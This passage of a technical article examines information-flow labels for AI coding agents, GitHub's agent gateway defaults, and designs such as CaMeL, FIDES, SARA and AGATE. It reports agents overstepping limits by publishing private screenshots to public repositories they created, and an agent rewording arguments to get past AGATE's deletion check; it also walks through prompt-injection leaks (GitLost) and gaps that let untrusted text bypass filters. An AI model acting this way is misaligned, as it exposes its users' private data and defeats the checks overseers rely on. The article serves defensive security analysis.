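Myers and Liskov similarly noted that, in their model, a program can safely handle data it has no right to read, because it can write the data only where the label allows. They added that checks on reading might still be worthwhile for sensitive data such as passwords, because such checks reduce the risk of exposure through covert channels, which are routes the system doesn't treat as outputs.

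An agent on GitHub could leak private text through the public logs of acme/widget's workflow if the monitor doesn't check them. Information can also escape without any text. In one of Denning's examples, a program sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero, so someone who later looks at *b* can learn about *a* even if that line never ran. Costa and colleagues accept that their labels restrict only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls may still infer a little from its choices. If acme's agent has never opened acme/payroll, its logs and choices can't reveal what is in there.

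The read rule also keeps the agent useful. Without it, an honest report of the date bug would lead the agent to read the code in acme/payroll, and it then couldn't reply to the person who reported the bug. The rule blocks that read, so the agent can still answer.

Acme therefore needs the secrecy rule to stop the leak in both orders, and the read rule to cover unwatched routes and preserve the public reply. The cross-repository rule deals with attacks that don't reveal anything. A stranger's issue might lead the agent to propose a harmful change to acme/payroll, and the secrecy rule would allow this because no private data leaves. Such a write could also make later labels wrong, since another run might read the stranger's words in acme/payroll and treat them as trusted.

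None of the three rules prevents a false security warning in acme/widget, which contains no private data and stays in the agent's own repository.

### Fixed and floating labels

In the acme runs, the agent's labels float, meaning they change with what the agent reads. An operator can instead fix them before the run. Denning called these dynamic and static binding.

With fixed labels, the monitor keeps out whatever doesn't fit. An agent with a high integrity requirement never receives a stranger's issue. An agent cleared for acme/payroll has the payroll tag from the start, even if it never opens that repository, so it can't post publicly at all. With floating labels, the agent can read both kinds of material but loses powers as it does so. For acme, the options look like this:

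| Labels | Sees the stranger's issue | Reads acme/payroll | Comments in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at high integrity, with the payroll tag | No | Yes | No |
| Fixed at low integrity, without the payroll tag | Yes | No | Yes |
| Floating, with the three rules | Yes | Only before it reads the issue | Only if it hasn't read acme/payroll |

The first two rows are close to the earlier split into a public and a private workflow, except that the private workflow can't read reports from strangers.

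An MCP gateway documented on pkg.go.dev offers both approaches. In "strict" mode, the gateway blocks a read that breaks the rules. In "filter" mode, it removes the forbidden items from a list and passes on the rest, so a request for thirty issues might return twenty-eight. In "propagate" mode, it allows the read and changes the agent's labels, adding the missing secrecy tags and dropping integrity tags that the new item lacks. All three modes block writes that break the rules. Propagate mode has no equivalent of acme's read rule, so an agent that had read a stranger's issue could still open a private file, and the check on writing would have to stop the leak.

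Fixed labels are easier to reason about. Denning explained that if a program may read only from classes that can flow into its own, and write only to classes that its own can flow into, every flow through it is permitted, including those that depend on its choices. The operator also knows in advance what the agent can do. But the agent works from incomplete information. GitHub logs the low-trust items it removes but doesn't tell the agent about them. If somebody asks an agent with such a filter how many users have reported the date bug, it may leave out all the newcomers and still give the total confidently.

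Floating labels suit triage better, because the agent has to read what strangers write. However, a small change in the order of steps can determine whether a run succeeds. Floating labels also give strangers some control over what the agent can do. An agent that sorts old issues before working on payroll could lose access to acme/payroll because one of those issues came from a new account. The person who wrote the issue couldn't steal anything this way but could stop the work.

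### Label creep

A floating context label can only become more restrictive during a run, because each new item can lower its integrity or add secrecy tags but can't raise its integrity or remove tags. This is known as label creep, and over a long run it may leave the agent without most of its powers.

Suppose acme has an agent that updates a shared component in three private repositories: payroll, billing and hiring. After the agent reads all three, its context has three secrecy tags. If each repository accepts only its own tag, the agent can't write to any of them, even though the whole job is private and nobody has attacked the agent. The maintainers could use a separate run with a new context for each repository, if nothing carries over between runs. But that doesn't work when the agent has to compare the three versions.

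Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a context label "can quickly become too restrictive". They report that fixed policies of this kind have reduced task completion by up to 30% on the AgentDojo tasks. They consider this comparison unfair because earlier studies counted a task as failed if the policy blocked a necessary step, while unprotected agents could act without approval. Some of those tasks would succeed if a person could approve the blocked steps.

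One response is to track values separately. The FIDES and CaMeL designs do this by keeping untrusted text out of the context that chooses the agent's actions. Another response is to let people make exceptions to the labels.

Endorsement raises an item's integrity. A maintainer at acme reads the stranger's issue, finds an ordinary bug report and marks it as approved. The issue then enters the context with high integrity, and the read rule lets the agent search acme/payroll. The approval should cover only the version the maintainer read, because the stranger can edit the issue later.

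Endorsing an item can take less effort than approving the actions that follow from it. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email with ten tasks, each of which needs a trusted context. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten; otherwise, once the agent reads it, the user has to approve ten separate calls. But any instruction the user overlooked in the email would also be trusted for the rest of the run.

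Endorsing the issue doesn't let acme's agent publish the payroll team's workaround for the date bug, because the context still has the payroll tag after the search. Publishing it requires declassification, a deliberate decision to send private data somewhere less private. Under Myers and Liskov's model, the payroll team could release its own workaround, but if the comment also drew on billing code, the billing team would also have to agree.

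A trusted program can make some of these releases. In Myers and Liskov's example of a medical study, a program with the patients' authority removes their names and other identifying details before researchers receive the records. Acme could similarly write a program that releases only the number of the version in which payroll fixed the bug. The program would be safe because it has a narrow job and doesn't follow the issue's instructions, but it couldn't explain a workaround in free text.

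Kolluri and colleagues let their agent ask for endorsement but gave it no general option to declassify. They argue that whether it is right to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve the particular call. That makes sense for acme, because a maintainer who sees the finished comment can check that it describes only the workaround, whereas removing the payroll tag from the whole context would also let the agent post a salary record. With one endorsement and one approved comment, the agent can do the job that narrower tokens couldn't make safe, but it no longer works unattended.

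### A leak without an attacker

In September 2026, the security company Glow found that agents had published private material without anyone tricking them into it. Its *PixelLeak* reports that agents working for developers at over 300 organisations posted more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. Some showed customer billing records or unreleased features.

In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to show that a visual change worked, usually with before-and-after screenshots. GitHub let people add images to a pull request through a web browser but not from the command line, where the agents worked. Many agents therefore put the images in a public repository and linked to them from the private pull request. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a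 billing screen that showed a utility company's records.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running Opus 5, on a private version of Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that reviewers couldn't see images stored in the private repository, so it created a public one. It was trying to do what the developer had asked. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

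The secrecy rule would block the upload, because the agent's context contains private code and data with that code's tag can't be written to a public repository. A detector of malicious instructions would find nothing in the developer's request, and integrity labels wouldn't help because the request and the company's own code are both trusted. The read rule would let the agent open the private code, and the cross-repository rule would let it write to the new repository.

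A more lenient version of the secrecy rule would have allowed the leak. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data out if the recipients are allowed to read it *or* if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. Costa and colleagues explain that this exception, called robust declassification, assumes a release was intentional if no untrusted text could have influenced it. The exception stops an attacker from triggering a release, but the screenshots show that the assumption can be wrong. The developers wanted their reviewers to see the images and hadn't decided to show them to everyone else. An organisation that is also worried about its agents' mistakes should require permission for the particular release, even if everything in the context is trusted.

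The monitor also has to detect the upload. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, outside the organisation's GitHub account. A gateway that checks only MCP calls would miss uploads that an agent makes from the command line on an employee's laptop. The check works better in the program that runs the agent. Microsoft and GitHub have built an experimental version into GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. It updates a context label after every tool result but doesn't yet cover all tools.

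The size of the leak is uncertain. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) noted that Glow hadn't published how it found and counted the images, or whether outsiders had downloaded any. Glow, which sells security products, also didn't name the organisations, as Markovic (2026) noted in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, so outsiders can't easily check the total. Whatever the total, the laboratory test is good evidence of how an agent can cause such a leak.

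GitHub (2026) removed the original obstacle on 1 September, four weeks before Glow published, by adding an option to attach images from the command line. A monitor with the secrecy rule would let the agent attach the screenshots to the private pull request, because that sink accepts the repository's tag, but would still refuse the public upload. Before this option existed, the same rule would have left the agent no permitted way to finish the task, and the developer would have had to add the screenshots by hand.

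## How does GitHub gate what its agents read and publish?

GitHub has built some of these rules into Agentic Workflows. An integrity filter removes posts by people outside the project before the agent can read them. Since July 2026, two more checks have limited how private data can reach public repositories. All three run in the MCP gateway.

### The five integrity levels

The filter assigns each issue, comment, pull request and commit to one of five levels. The starting level depends on who wrote the item, whether a maintainer has merged it, and whether the repository is public or private. GitHub lists them from most to least trusted:

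| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Posts by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a branch inside a public repository; everything in a private repository; posts by recognised bots |
| unapproved | Posts by past contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Posts by people with no earlier connection to the project |
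| blocked | Anything by a user on the block list |

The filter takes each author's relationship to the repository from GitHub's records. Most levels reflect whether a trusted person had a chance to reject the item. A stranger's code counts as merged once a maintainer has accepted it. A pull request from a branch in a public repository counts as approved, presumably because only someone with write access can push that branch.

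The workflow's author can set a minimum level, `min-integrity`, to anything except "blocked". The gateway then removes anything lower from the results of the agent's tool calls. If the author doesn't set a minimum, GitHub applies "approved" in public repositories and no minimum in private and internal ones.

Until a release on 21 March 2026, the public default didn't apply to workflows that signed in as a GitHub App, according to GitHub. GitHub recommends Apps for workflows that need access to several repositories, so the exception probably covered some of those that could leak the most private data.

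### Raising and lowering an item's level

A workflow's author can list users to trust or block, and choose labels that raise or lower the level of an issue or pull request. These settings can conflict, so the gateway goes through them in a fixed order and applies the first that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level is none.
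3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the level is at least approved.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is at least approved.
5. Otherwise, the item keeps its starting level.

"At least" means that trusting an author never lowers an item that is already merged. A refusal label can lower any item, including a maintainer's own issue.

Suppose acme uses "reviewed" as its approval label and "hold" as its refusal label. The last four columns of this table show which items reach the agent at each minimum level:

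| Item in acme/widget | Starting level | Final level | merged | approved | unapproved | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new user's bug report, no labels | none | none | No | No | No | Yes |
| A past contributor's bug report, no labels | unapproved | unapproved | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new user's pull request, merged by a maintainer | merged | merged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A maintainer's issue with both labels | approved | none | No | No | No | Yes |

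With the public default, only the merged pull request reaches the agent. If a maintainer adds "reviewed" to the new user's report, its level rises to approved and the agent can read it too. If acme puts that user on the block list instead, the agent can't read the report at any setting.

A workflow whose minimum is `none` still reads the maintainer's issue. GitHub includes this case in the tests a gateway has to pass, so the behaviour is deliberate. A team that labels an issue "do-not-automate" might expect every agent to ignore it, but such a workflow would still read it.

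Maintainers can also change an item's level with an emoji reaction if the workflow's author enables this. By default, a thumbs-up or heart raises the item to approved, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to none. If maintainers disagree, the disapproval takes precedence, according to GitHub Next. Reactions work on individual comments, whereas GitHub's labels apply only to whole issues and pull requests.

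A reaction counts only if the person who left it is trusted enough, normally an owner, member or collaborator. The published rule for approval labels requires only that the label is present. People need at least the triage role to add one, but an agent may be able to add labels too. One of GitHub Next's examples uses "triaged" as an approval label, which would be risky in a repository with a triage agent, because a stranger's issue could lead the agent to add the label that makes the issue trusted. Acme should make sure its agent can't apply any approval label.

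### When a trusted account posts untrusted text

The filter judges text by the account that posted it. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, anything the attacker posts from it still counts as approved. It adds that the sandbox, the firewall and the limits on writes would restrict the damage.

A security team that discovers the takeover can add the account to an organisation-wide block list. The gateway combines this list with each workflow's own, so the team doesn't have to edit each workflow.

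But filtering is incomplete in the setup steps that run before the agent starts, where a workflow can fetch issues from GitHub with command-line tools and save them for the agent. A separate proxy filters the results by minimum level and permitted repository, but GitHub notes that it doesn't apply the block list, the trusted users or the labels. The hijacked account's posts start at approved, so a setup step could still collect them after the team has blocked the account. A setup step would also miss a stranger's report that a maintainer had labelled as reviewed, because the proxy ignores the label.

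Bots can also carry a stranger's text past the filter without any takeover. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automating repository maintenance, includes github-actions among the bots whose posts count as approved. Workflows that post with the standard Actions token normally appear under that name. Suppose acme's triage agent replies to a stranger's issue and repeats part of it. The issue is at level none, but the reply is at approved, so another agent with the default minimum could read the stranger's request in the reply even though the filter hid the original.

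Under the label rules in the previous section, the reply would have kept the stranger's low integrity. GitHub's filter instead assigns a new level based on who posted the reply. Workflow authors can add bots to the trusted list, but they can't use the same setting to remove GitHub's built-in ones. Acme could reduce the risk by having its triage agent apply fixed labels where possible, since these can't include the stranger's wording.

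### Triage and the default minimum

With the public default, the filter hides the posts a triage agent most needs to read. Most people who report a bug in a library have probably never contributed code to it, so their reports are at level none.

GitHub Next suggests lowering the minimum level for triage to `unapproved`, which lets in regular contributors but still excludes people with no history. GitHub's guide uses the same setting for Repo Assist, a triage workflow it recommends as a starting point for public repositories. The guide says Repo Assist sees everything that comes in, including posts from untrusted users, but its own table puts people with no earlier connection at `none`, which is below that minimum.

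The minimum that fits acme's purpose is `none`. GitHub recommends this setting for spam detection and work on public data, provided somebody reviews the workflow's outputs before they take effect. Acme wants its agent to reply without waiting for a maintainer, so it would be using the most open setting without that review.

In the guide, limited outputs are meant to make a lower minimum safe. Repo Assist can only add labels and post comments. Agents that change code run later and accept only approved or merged content. This is a sensible way to stop a stranger's issue from leading to an unwanted code change. It doesn't prevent leaks, because a comment can publish a private file, as one did in GitLost. The guide also shows how to cap a workflow at five runs an hour, which would slow an attacker who keeps rewording an issue.

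### The issue that starts the run

It isn't clear whether the filter always checks the issue that triggers a workflow. If an agent gets the issue's text by calling a tool, the result passes through the gateway. But the workflow can also insert the title and body directly into the agent's instructions when the run starts.

GitHub's documentation describes the filter in two ways. The maintenance guide says that it removes untrusted content before the agent's context is put together. The reference guide more specifically describes checks on the results of tool calls and on the command-line requests made in setup steps. Neither check would cover text that the workflow inserts directly.

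The reference guide's account is probably more accurate, because it explains where each check takes place. It would also explain how Repo Assist can see every new issue even though its minimum is set to unapproved. The new issue would arrive with the event that started the run, while the filter would still hide other strangers' posts when the agent searched for them.

An operator should therefore assume that the triggering issue can reach the agent whatever the minimum is. GitHub cleans the text, as described earlier, but that doesn't make its author trustworthy. A safer option is to decide whether to start the agent at all. The maintenance guide describes a setting that skips runs according to the author's relationship to the repository. Its example skips comments from owners, members and collaborators, so that a moderation agent deals only with outsiders. A workflow for trusted contributors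 could use the same setting to skip outsiders instead. Acme couldn't do that, because its agent has to answer strangers.

### Keeping private data out of public repositories

The integrity filter could not stop a leak between repositories. GitHub Next explained that the gateway labelled data from private repositories and tracked where it went, but didn't yet use those labels to block anything.

The gateway had a rule for writes. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's documentation from April, describes a list of secrecy tags that each output would accept. If a workflow could read only certain private repositories, the list contained their tags. By default, a workflow could read all repositories, and the list contained a wildcard that accepted every tag. The settings that MCP Directory reproduced from Noma's test show this wildcard, so the rule would not have blocked any private data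 in that test.

In July, GitHub added two checks for workflows that run in public repositories. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Configuration*, the published schema for the gateway's settings, describes both as defaults.

When the gateway detects that it is running in a public repository, it limits reading by restricting the agent's GitHub tools to public repositories, even if the token covers private ones. It also refuses writes by any agent that has picked up a secrecy tag if the workflow's own repository is public. The list of accepted tags no longer has any effect there, so a wildcard can't let private data through.

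The check on reading keeps the agent from reading private repositories. The check on writing is useful if someone has switched off the check on reading, or if labelled private data comes from another source, such as a company's bug tracker.

A workflow's author can opt out with a setting called `private-to-public-flows`, which takes two forms:

| Setting | Check on reading | Check on writing | Permitted in strict mode |
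|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | On | On | Yes |
| A list of servers | On | Off for those servers | Yes |
| `allow` | Off | Off | No |

The compiler turns the author's instructions into a runnable workflow. In strict mode, it rejects some risky settings. According to GitHub's *feat* (2026), the pull request that introduced the opt-out, the compiler treats `allow` as an error in this mode. GitHub merged the pull request on 12 July.

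The list is for outputs that aren't really public. If acme's workflow in acme/widget also sent messages to a private staff chat, the maintainers could exempt the chat server without letting the agent read acme/payroll. The compiler rejects names that don't match a server in the workflow, which should catch some mistakes.

The `allow` form is much broader. It removes the restriction on reading and returns writes to the older list of accepted tags. For a workflow that can read all repositories, that list is again the wildcard. Someone auditing a workflow should also look at the gateway's environment variables, because one of them can switch off the check on reading by itself.

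### What applies by default now

The defaults differ sharply between public and private repositories:

| Default | Workflow in a public repository | Workflow in a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum integrity | approved | None |
| Private repositories the GitHub tools can read | None | Its own, and any others that an added token covers |
| Writing after reading private data | Refused | Depends on the list of accepted tags |

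When a workflow runs in a public repository, the gateway now changes the default setting for which repositories an agent may read from "all", meaning everything the token can access, to "public". Some of GitHub's documentation can give a different impression because it lists "all" as the default.

Acme's original design therefore no longer works with the default settings. The agent runs in the public repository acme/widget, so the gateway would block its search of the payroll code on every run, even if an honest user had reported the date bug. This is stricter than the read rule described earlier, which would block the search only after the agent had read a stranger's text.

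The maintainers could get the payroll check back by setting `allow`, but that would remove both protections from an agent that reads strangers' posts. If they used the environment variable instead, the agent could read acme/payroll but couldn't comment in acme/widget, which a triage agent needs to do. They could also split the work between a public and a private workflow, as described earlier.

GitHub turns off the check on reading when the GitHub tools serve only an enclave, which is a separate agent session that shares the gateway with the main agent but has its own labels and rules. Acme's enclave could read the payroll code while the main agent stayed free of the payroll tag and could still comment. Whether this is safe depends on what the enclave can pass back to the main agent. A yes or no on whether payroll uses the faulty function reveals very little, but a paragraph of free text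 could contain a salary.

### GitLost under the current defaults

Each step of the GitLost leak now meets a different gate:

| Step | In Noma's test | Under the current defaults |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the issue | Succeeded | Depends on who wrote it and how it arrived |
| The agent reads the private README | Succeeded | The gateway refuses, because the workflow's repository is public |
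| The agent posts the README in a comment | Succeeded | The gateway would refuse if the agent had the private repository's tag |

The integrity filter's result depends on which account opened the issue, and neither Levi nor MCP Directory identifies that account. The text is signed by a sales executive, but the filter ignores signatures. If Noma's researchers used the account that owned the repository, the issue counted as approved and would have passed the public default. If they used an outside account with no history there, the issue was at level none, and the filter should have removed it from any tool result.

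Assigning the issue didn't change its level, because assignment can't raise it. GitHub can also check the role of whoever triggers a run, which in this test was whoever assigned the issue. A maintainer who assigns a stranger's issue could pass that check even though the stranger wrote the text.

According to MCP Directory, the integrity filter was already running when the attack succeeded. If it used the public default, either the author counted as trusted or the text reached the agent without passing through the filter. The second would be more worrying, because a real stranger could then do the same. The test doesn't show which happened, so it isn't good evidence that the filter fails against outsiders, or that it would have protected a real organisation.

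The filter's rules also didn't require removing the private README. Everything in a private repository counts as at least "approved", because the levels measure whether content is safe for the agent to read, not whether the agent should be allowed to reveal it. Raising the minimum level wouldn't reliably have helped, since a file on the default branch counts as "merged".

The two newer checks work regardless of who wrote the issue. The agent could still follow the request and ask for the README, but the gateway would refuse to fetch it. If someone switched off only that check, the agent would get the file and its secrecy tag, and the gateway would then refuse to post the comment.

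Ordinary code can block the GitLost leak without improving the model, although The Next Web reported early on that, according to the researchers, code couldn't fix the flaw. The researchers may be right about prompt injection, because the model can still mistake a stranger's request for its task.

The protection also depends on the gateway working as documented, and the exception for Apps that GitHub removed in March shows that a default can have gaps. If an operator sets `allow`, the leak can succeed again unless the model refuses the request or the scan of proposed outputs catches it. Noma got past safeguards of these kinds by rewording its issue.

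### Private data that the checks miss

A workflow in a private repository can still publish to a public one. Its author can direct its comments to another repository, but the write check always uses the visibility of the workflow's own repository. Suppose acme moves its triage agent into acme/payroll, has it read the issues in acme/widget every hour, and gives it permission to reply there. The maintainers might think this is safer because the workflow and its logs are now private.

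They would lose all three default protections. A private repository has no minimum integrity, so the agent could read issues from any stranger. The restriction to public repositories wouldn't apply, so the agent could read the payroll files. And the gateway would treat the output as private, even though the comments appeared in public.

The list of accepted tags wouldn't help either. According to the gateway's April documentation, the list is derived from what the workflow may read, so a workflow with access to acme/payroll would also accept the payroll tag on its outputs. This is reasonable when the output goes back to acme/payroll, but not when it goes to acme/widget. To make this safe, acme would have to stop the private workflow from writing to public repositories, or have someone check each comment.

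The other gap is files that don't pass through the gateway. If a fixed step copies folders from acme/payroll into the agent's workspace, as described earlier, the agent reads them from disk. The gateway attaches secrecy tags only to data that passes through it, so it would have no record that the agent had read anything private.

A workflow in acme/widget could use this method with every default switched on. The agent's GitHub tools could not open acme/payroll, but the copied code would already be in the workspace, and the gateway would detect no secrecy tag when the agent proposed a public comment. The maintainers should therefore copy only files that could safely be made public.

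## Can gating follow single values instead of the whole context?

If acme's agent has one label for its whole context, it loses access to acme/payroll for the rest of the run once it reads a stranger's report, even for a search the maintainers asked for in advance. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, reduce this loss by labelling individual values. They keep the stranger's text away from the model that chooses the actions, so the agent can handle a report without losing its other powers.

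### A planner that doesn't read the data

Both designs build on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023, which splits the agent into a privileged model that can call tools but sees only trusted instructions, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the untrusted text by a variable name, so it can pass the text along without reading it.

This split protects the choice of actions but not their details. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who alters a recipient's address or a file name in a document that the agent retrieves. If the address is altered, the agent still sends one email, as planned, but to the wrong person. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL closes this gap by tracking every value the agent handles and checking policies whenever the agent calls a tool.

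Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short Python program before any tool has run.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and stores each result with a record of its sources.
3. If the program needs a summary of untrusted text, the quarantined model writes it. The summary keeps the sources of the text it came from.
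4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their sources against the operator's policies. One policy might block an email based on private data if the recipient has no right to read that data.

The program can contain branches, for example to search one folder if a report concerns dates and another if it concerns currencies. A stranger's report can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one. The privileged model has to know the format of each tool's results because it writes the code that handles them before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add full descriptions of the results to their test tools.

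FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. It compares the labels on each new tool result with those on the context. If adding the result would lower the context's integrity or add a secrecy tag, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this for single fields, so the model might see an email's date but not its subject or text. An operator can also require a trusted source for a message's recipient while letting its text draw on an untrusted web page.

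The planner can use a hidden value in two ways. It can inspect the variable, which adds the contents and their labels to its context. Or it can query a quarantined model about the variable and restrict the form of the answer, for example to "yes" or "no", or to one item from a list.

FIDES records the form of the answer in its label, because the form limits how much information the answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among *n* items at most log₂ *n* bits, while free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore let a yes-or-no answer about a stranger's text influence an action that the text itself may not influence. This small, deliberate exception to the integrity rule relies on the assumption that one bit is too little to hold an instruction.

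### The acme task under FIDES

Suppose acme's maintainers ask the agent to work out which library function a report concerns, check whether payroll uses it, tell the payroll team privately, and reply to the user in public. They apply the three rules described earlier to each call and its arguments, except that the agent may act on a function name from a stranger's report if the name is on a fixed list of the library's public functions.

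| Step | What the planner does | What it sees | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the new issue | A variable, `issue`, in place of the title and text | Permits |
| 2 | Asks the quarantined model which function `issue` concerns, with the fixed list as the possible answers | A variable, `function` | Permits |
| 3 | Inspects `function` | The name of the date function | Permits, because the name is on the list |
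| 4 | Searches the source code in acme/payroll for that name | A variable, `matches`, with the payroll tag | Permits, because no free text from the stranger has entered the context |
| 5 | Opens an issue in acme/payroll containing `matches` and the public issue's number | A variable holding the confirmation | Permits, because that repository accepts the payroll tag |
| 6 | Posts a public comment that thanks the user and names the function | A confirmation | Permits, because the comment has no payroll tag |

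With a single label on the context, the monitor would have refused step 4. Here the agent completes the job, and the planner never reads the stranger's text or the payroll code. If it tried to include `matches` in the public comment, the monitor would refuse the call because the argument has the payroll tag.

Now suppose the issue asks for the salary records. The quarantined model may well try to obey the request, but it can return only a function name from the list. At worst, the agent searches payroll for the wrong function and sends the payroll team a useless report.

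The maintainers might also want to tell the user whether the bug affects other acme software. That answer comes from private code, so they would have to let the agent release one bit. A stranger could then open an issue about each function and learn which ones payroll uses. The maintainers may decide this doesn't matter.

However, they should keep `issue` out of the question about the payroll code. If the quarantined model read `issue` and the code together, the stranger's text could lead it to answer a different question, such as whether a password begins with "a", and enough such one-bit answers would reveal the whole password.

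Publishing the payroll team's workaround would still require a person's permission, because its description has the payroll tag under either kind of labelling.

### How many tasks FIDES completes

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, set in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack account. They also tested a basic agent with one label on its whole context, so comparing the two shows what the finer labels add. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

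| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic agent, one label on the context | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The basic agent completed half as many tasks with the single label, and FIDES recovered about a fifth of that loss. Both designs stopped every attack that broke the rules, while the basic agent without rules carried out 152. When the researchers turned off FIDES's rules and left only the variables, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could inspect a hidden value and act on it.

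GPT-4o caused some of the remaining failures by confusing variable names and making unnecessary calls that lowered the context's integrity. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the single label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Other failures were intended, because some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

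The perfect record against attacks depends on how the researchers labelled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test suite used it. Acme's maintainers wouldn't have a list of future attacks, and the rules can't protect a field wrongly marked as trusted.

The tested version of FIDES also left out restricted answers, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. The second and third steps of the acme run above depend on restricted answers, so the results don't show how well that run would work.

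FIDES fails to complete some tasks without human help because its planner isn't shown the rules and may inspect a variable unnecessarily. Kolluri and colleagues built a version called Prudentia that shows the planner the labels and policies. With the model o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for the agent with one label for its whole context. The monitor enforces the same rules in each case, so the improvement doesn't weaken the protection.

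### CaMeL and a more permissive alternative

CaMeL's strict separation has stopped nearly all attacks in tests but often prevented the agent from finishing its work. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) compares CaMeL with SARA, which lets the agent read untrusted text and checks the actions that follow.

SARA first derives a list of permitted effects from the user's request. A separate model examines each tool result and records any action requested in it, including details such as a recipient. If the model has recorded any, SARA reviews each later call that would have a real effect. To pass, the call must be covered by the user's goal and supported by earlier authorised steps, and every argument must have an acceptable source.

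For example, a user might ask an agent to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can take the file's name from a search result because it needs the name to finish the task. If the report contains an instruction to send a copy to somebody else, SARA should refuse because the user never authorised that recipient. An address that a stranger proposed also doesn't become acceptable just because it reappears in a later tool result. Without this last rule, the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 0.65%.

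SARA's developers tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks depend more than AgentDojo's on what the agent finds while working. All figures in the table are percentages, and the completion rates are from runs without attacks.

| Test and model | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | SARA | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
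| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 72.5 | 40.9 | 66.7 | 15.8 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 65.0 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 16.1 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 71.7 | 81.2 | 33.3 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.0 | 49.4 | 67.1 | 30.9 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

CaMeL lost between 16 and 40 percentage points in these runs, whereas *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* described its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an unprotected agent's. However, the figures for these runs come from the developers of a competing system, and both models are small and old by current standards.

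CaMeL seems to hinder stronger models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original designers, tested groups of cooperating agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Running CaMeL in every agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Even the smaller drop would leave a lot of work unfinished for a team that has automated its triage.

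SARA leaves the agent more useful but relies on models to judge what a text urges and what the user authorised. Its developers say it offers no formal guarantee. It records who proposed an action, but not which data is private. Acme's maintainers have authorised public comments, so SARA would have to judge from the request and the text whether a particular comment should contain a salary.

Both systems also need more computation. In the AgentDojo attack runs with GPT-4o-mini, the models processed about 13,500 input tokens (pieces of text) per task without a defence, 28,100 with CaMeL and 25,900 with SARA.

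### How paraphrase removes the evidence

In CaMeL and FIDES, a summary keeps the labels of its sources however the quarantined model words it. AGATE, the September 2026 system that compares what an agent sends with what it has read, stores 12-character stretches of each source and looks for them in later tool calls. This makes AGATE easier to add to existing software, and Zhang and colleagues connected it to three agent programs without changing the programs' code. But AGATE can fail to link reworded text to its source, because a paraphrase may share few 12-character stretches with the original and a translation may share none.

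In one test, an agent had to clean up a mailbox and could permanently delete messages only if it had standing permission. Its memory file contained a forged note that it did. AGATE refused a call because of where the call's data came from, but the agent then rewrote the arguments, and its call to the deletion tool went through. The tool was only a simulation, but the agent got past the check without an attacker supplying new wording.

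AGATE issued eight refusals across six of the eleven harmless scenarios. Five were for ordinary reuse of a file's contents, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. The researchers didn't measure how many of these tasks the agent finished anyway, so six in eleven isn't a task failure rate.

Each of the study's 153 "attack-chain records" describes a sequence of steps that the researchers tried on an agent and whether the agent carried it out or refused, so the total is not a count of blocked attacks. The researchers ran many of the sequences without AGATE to see what unprotected agents would do. The test of AGATE's rules on business tools covered 12 scenarios and counted refusals, so it doesn't give a success rate against attacks.

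### How one agent can launder another's text

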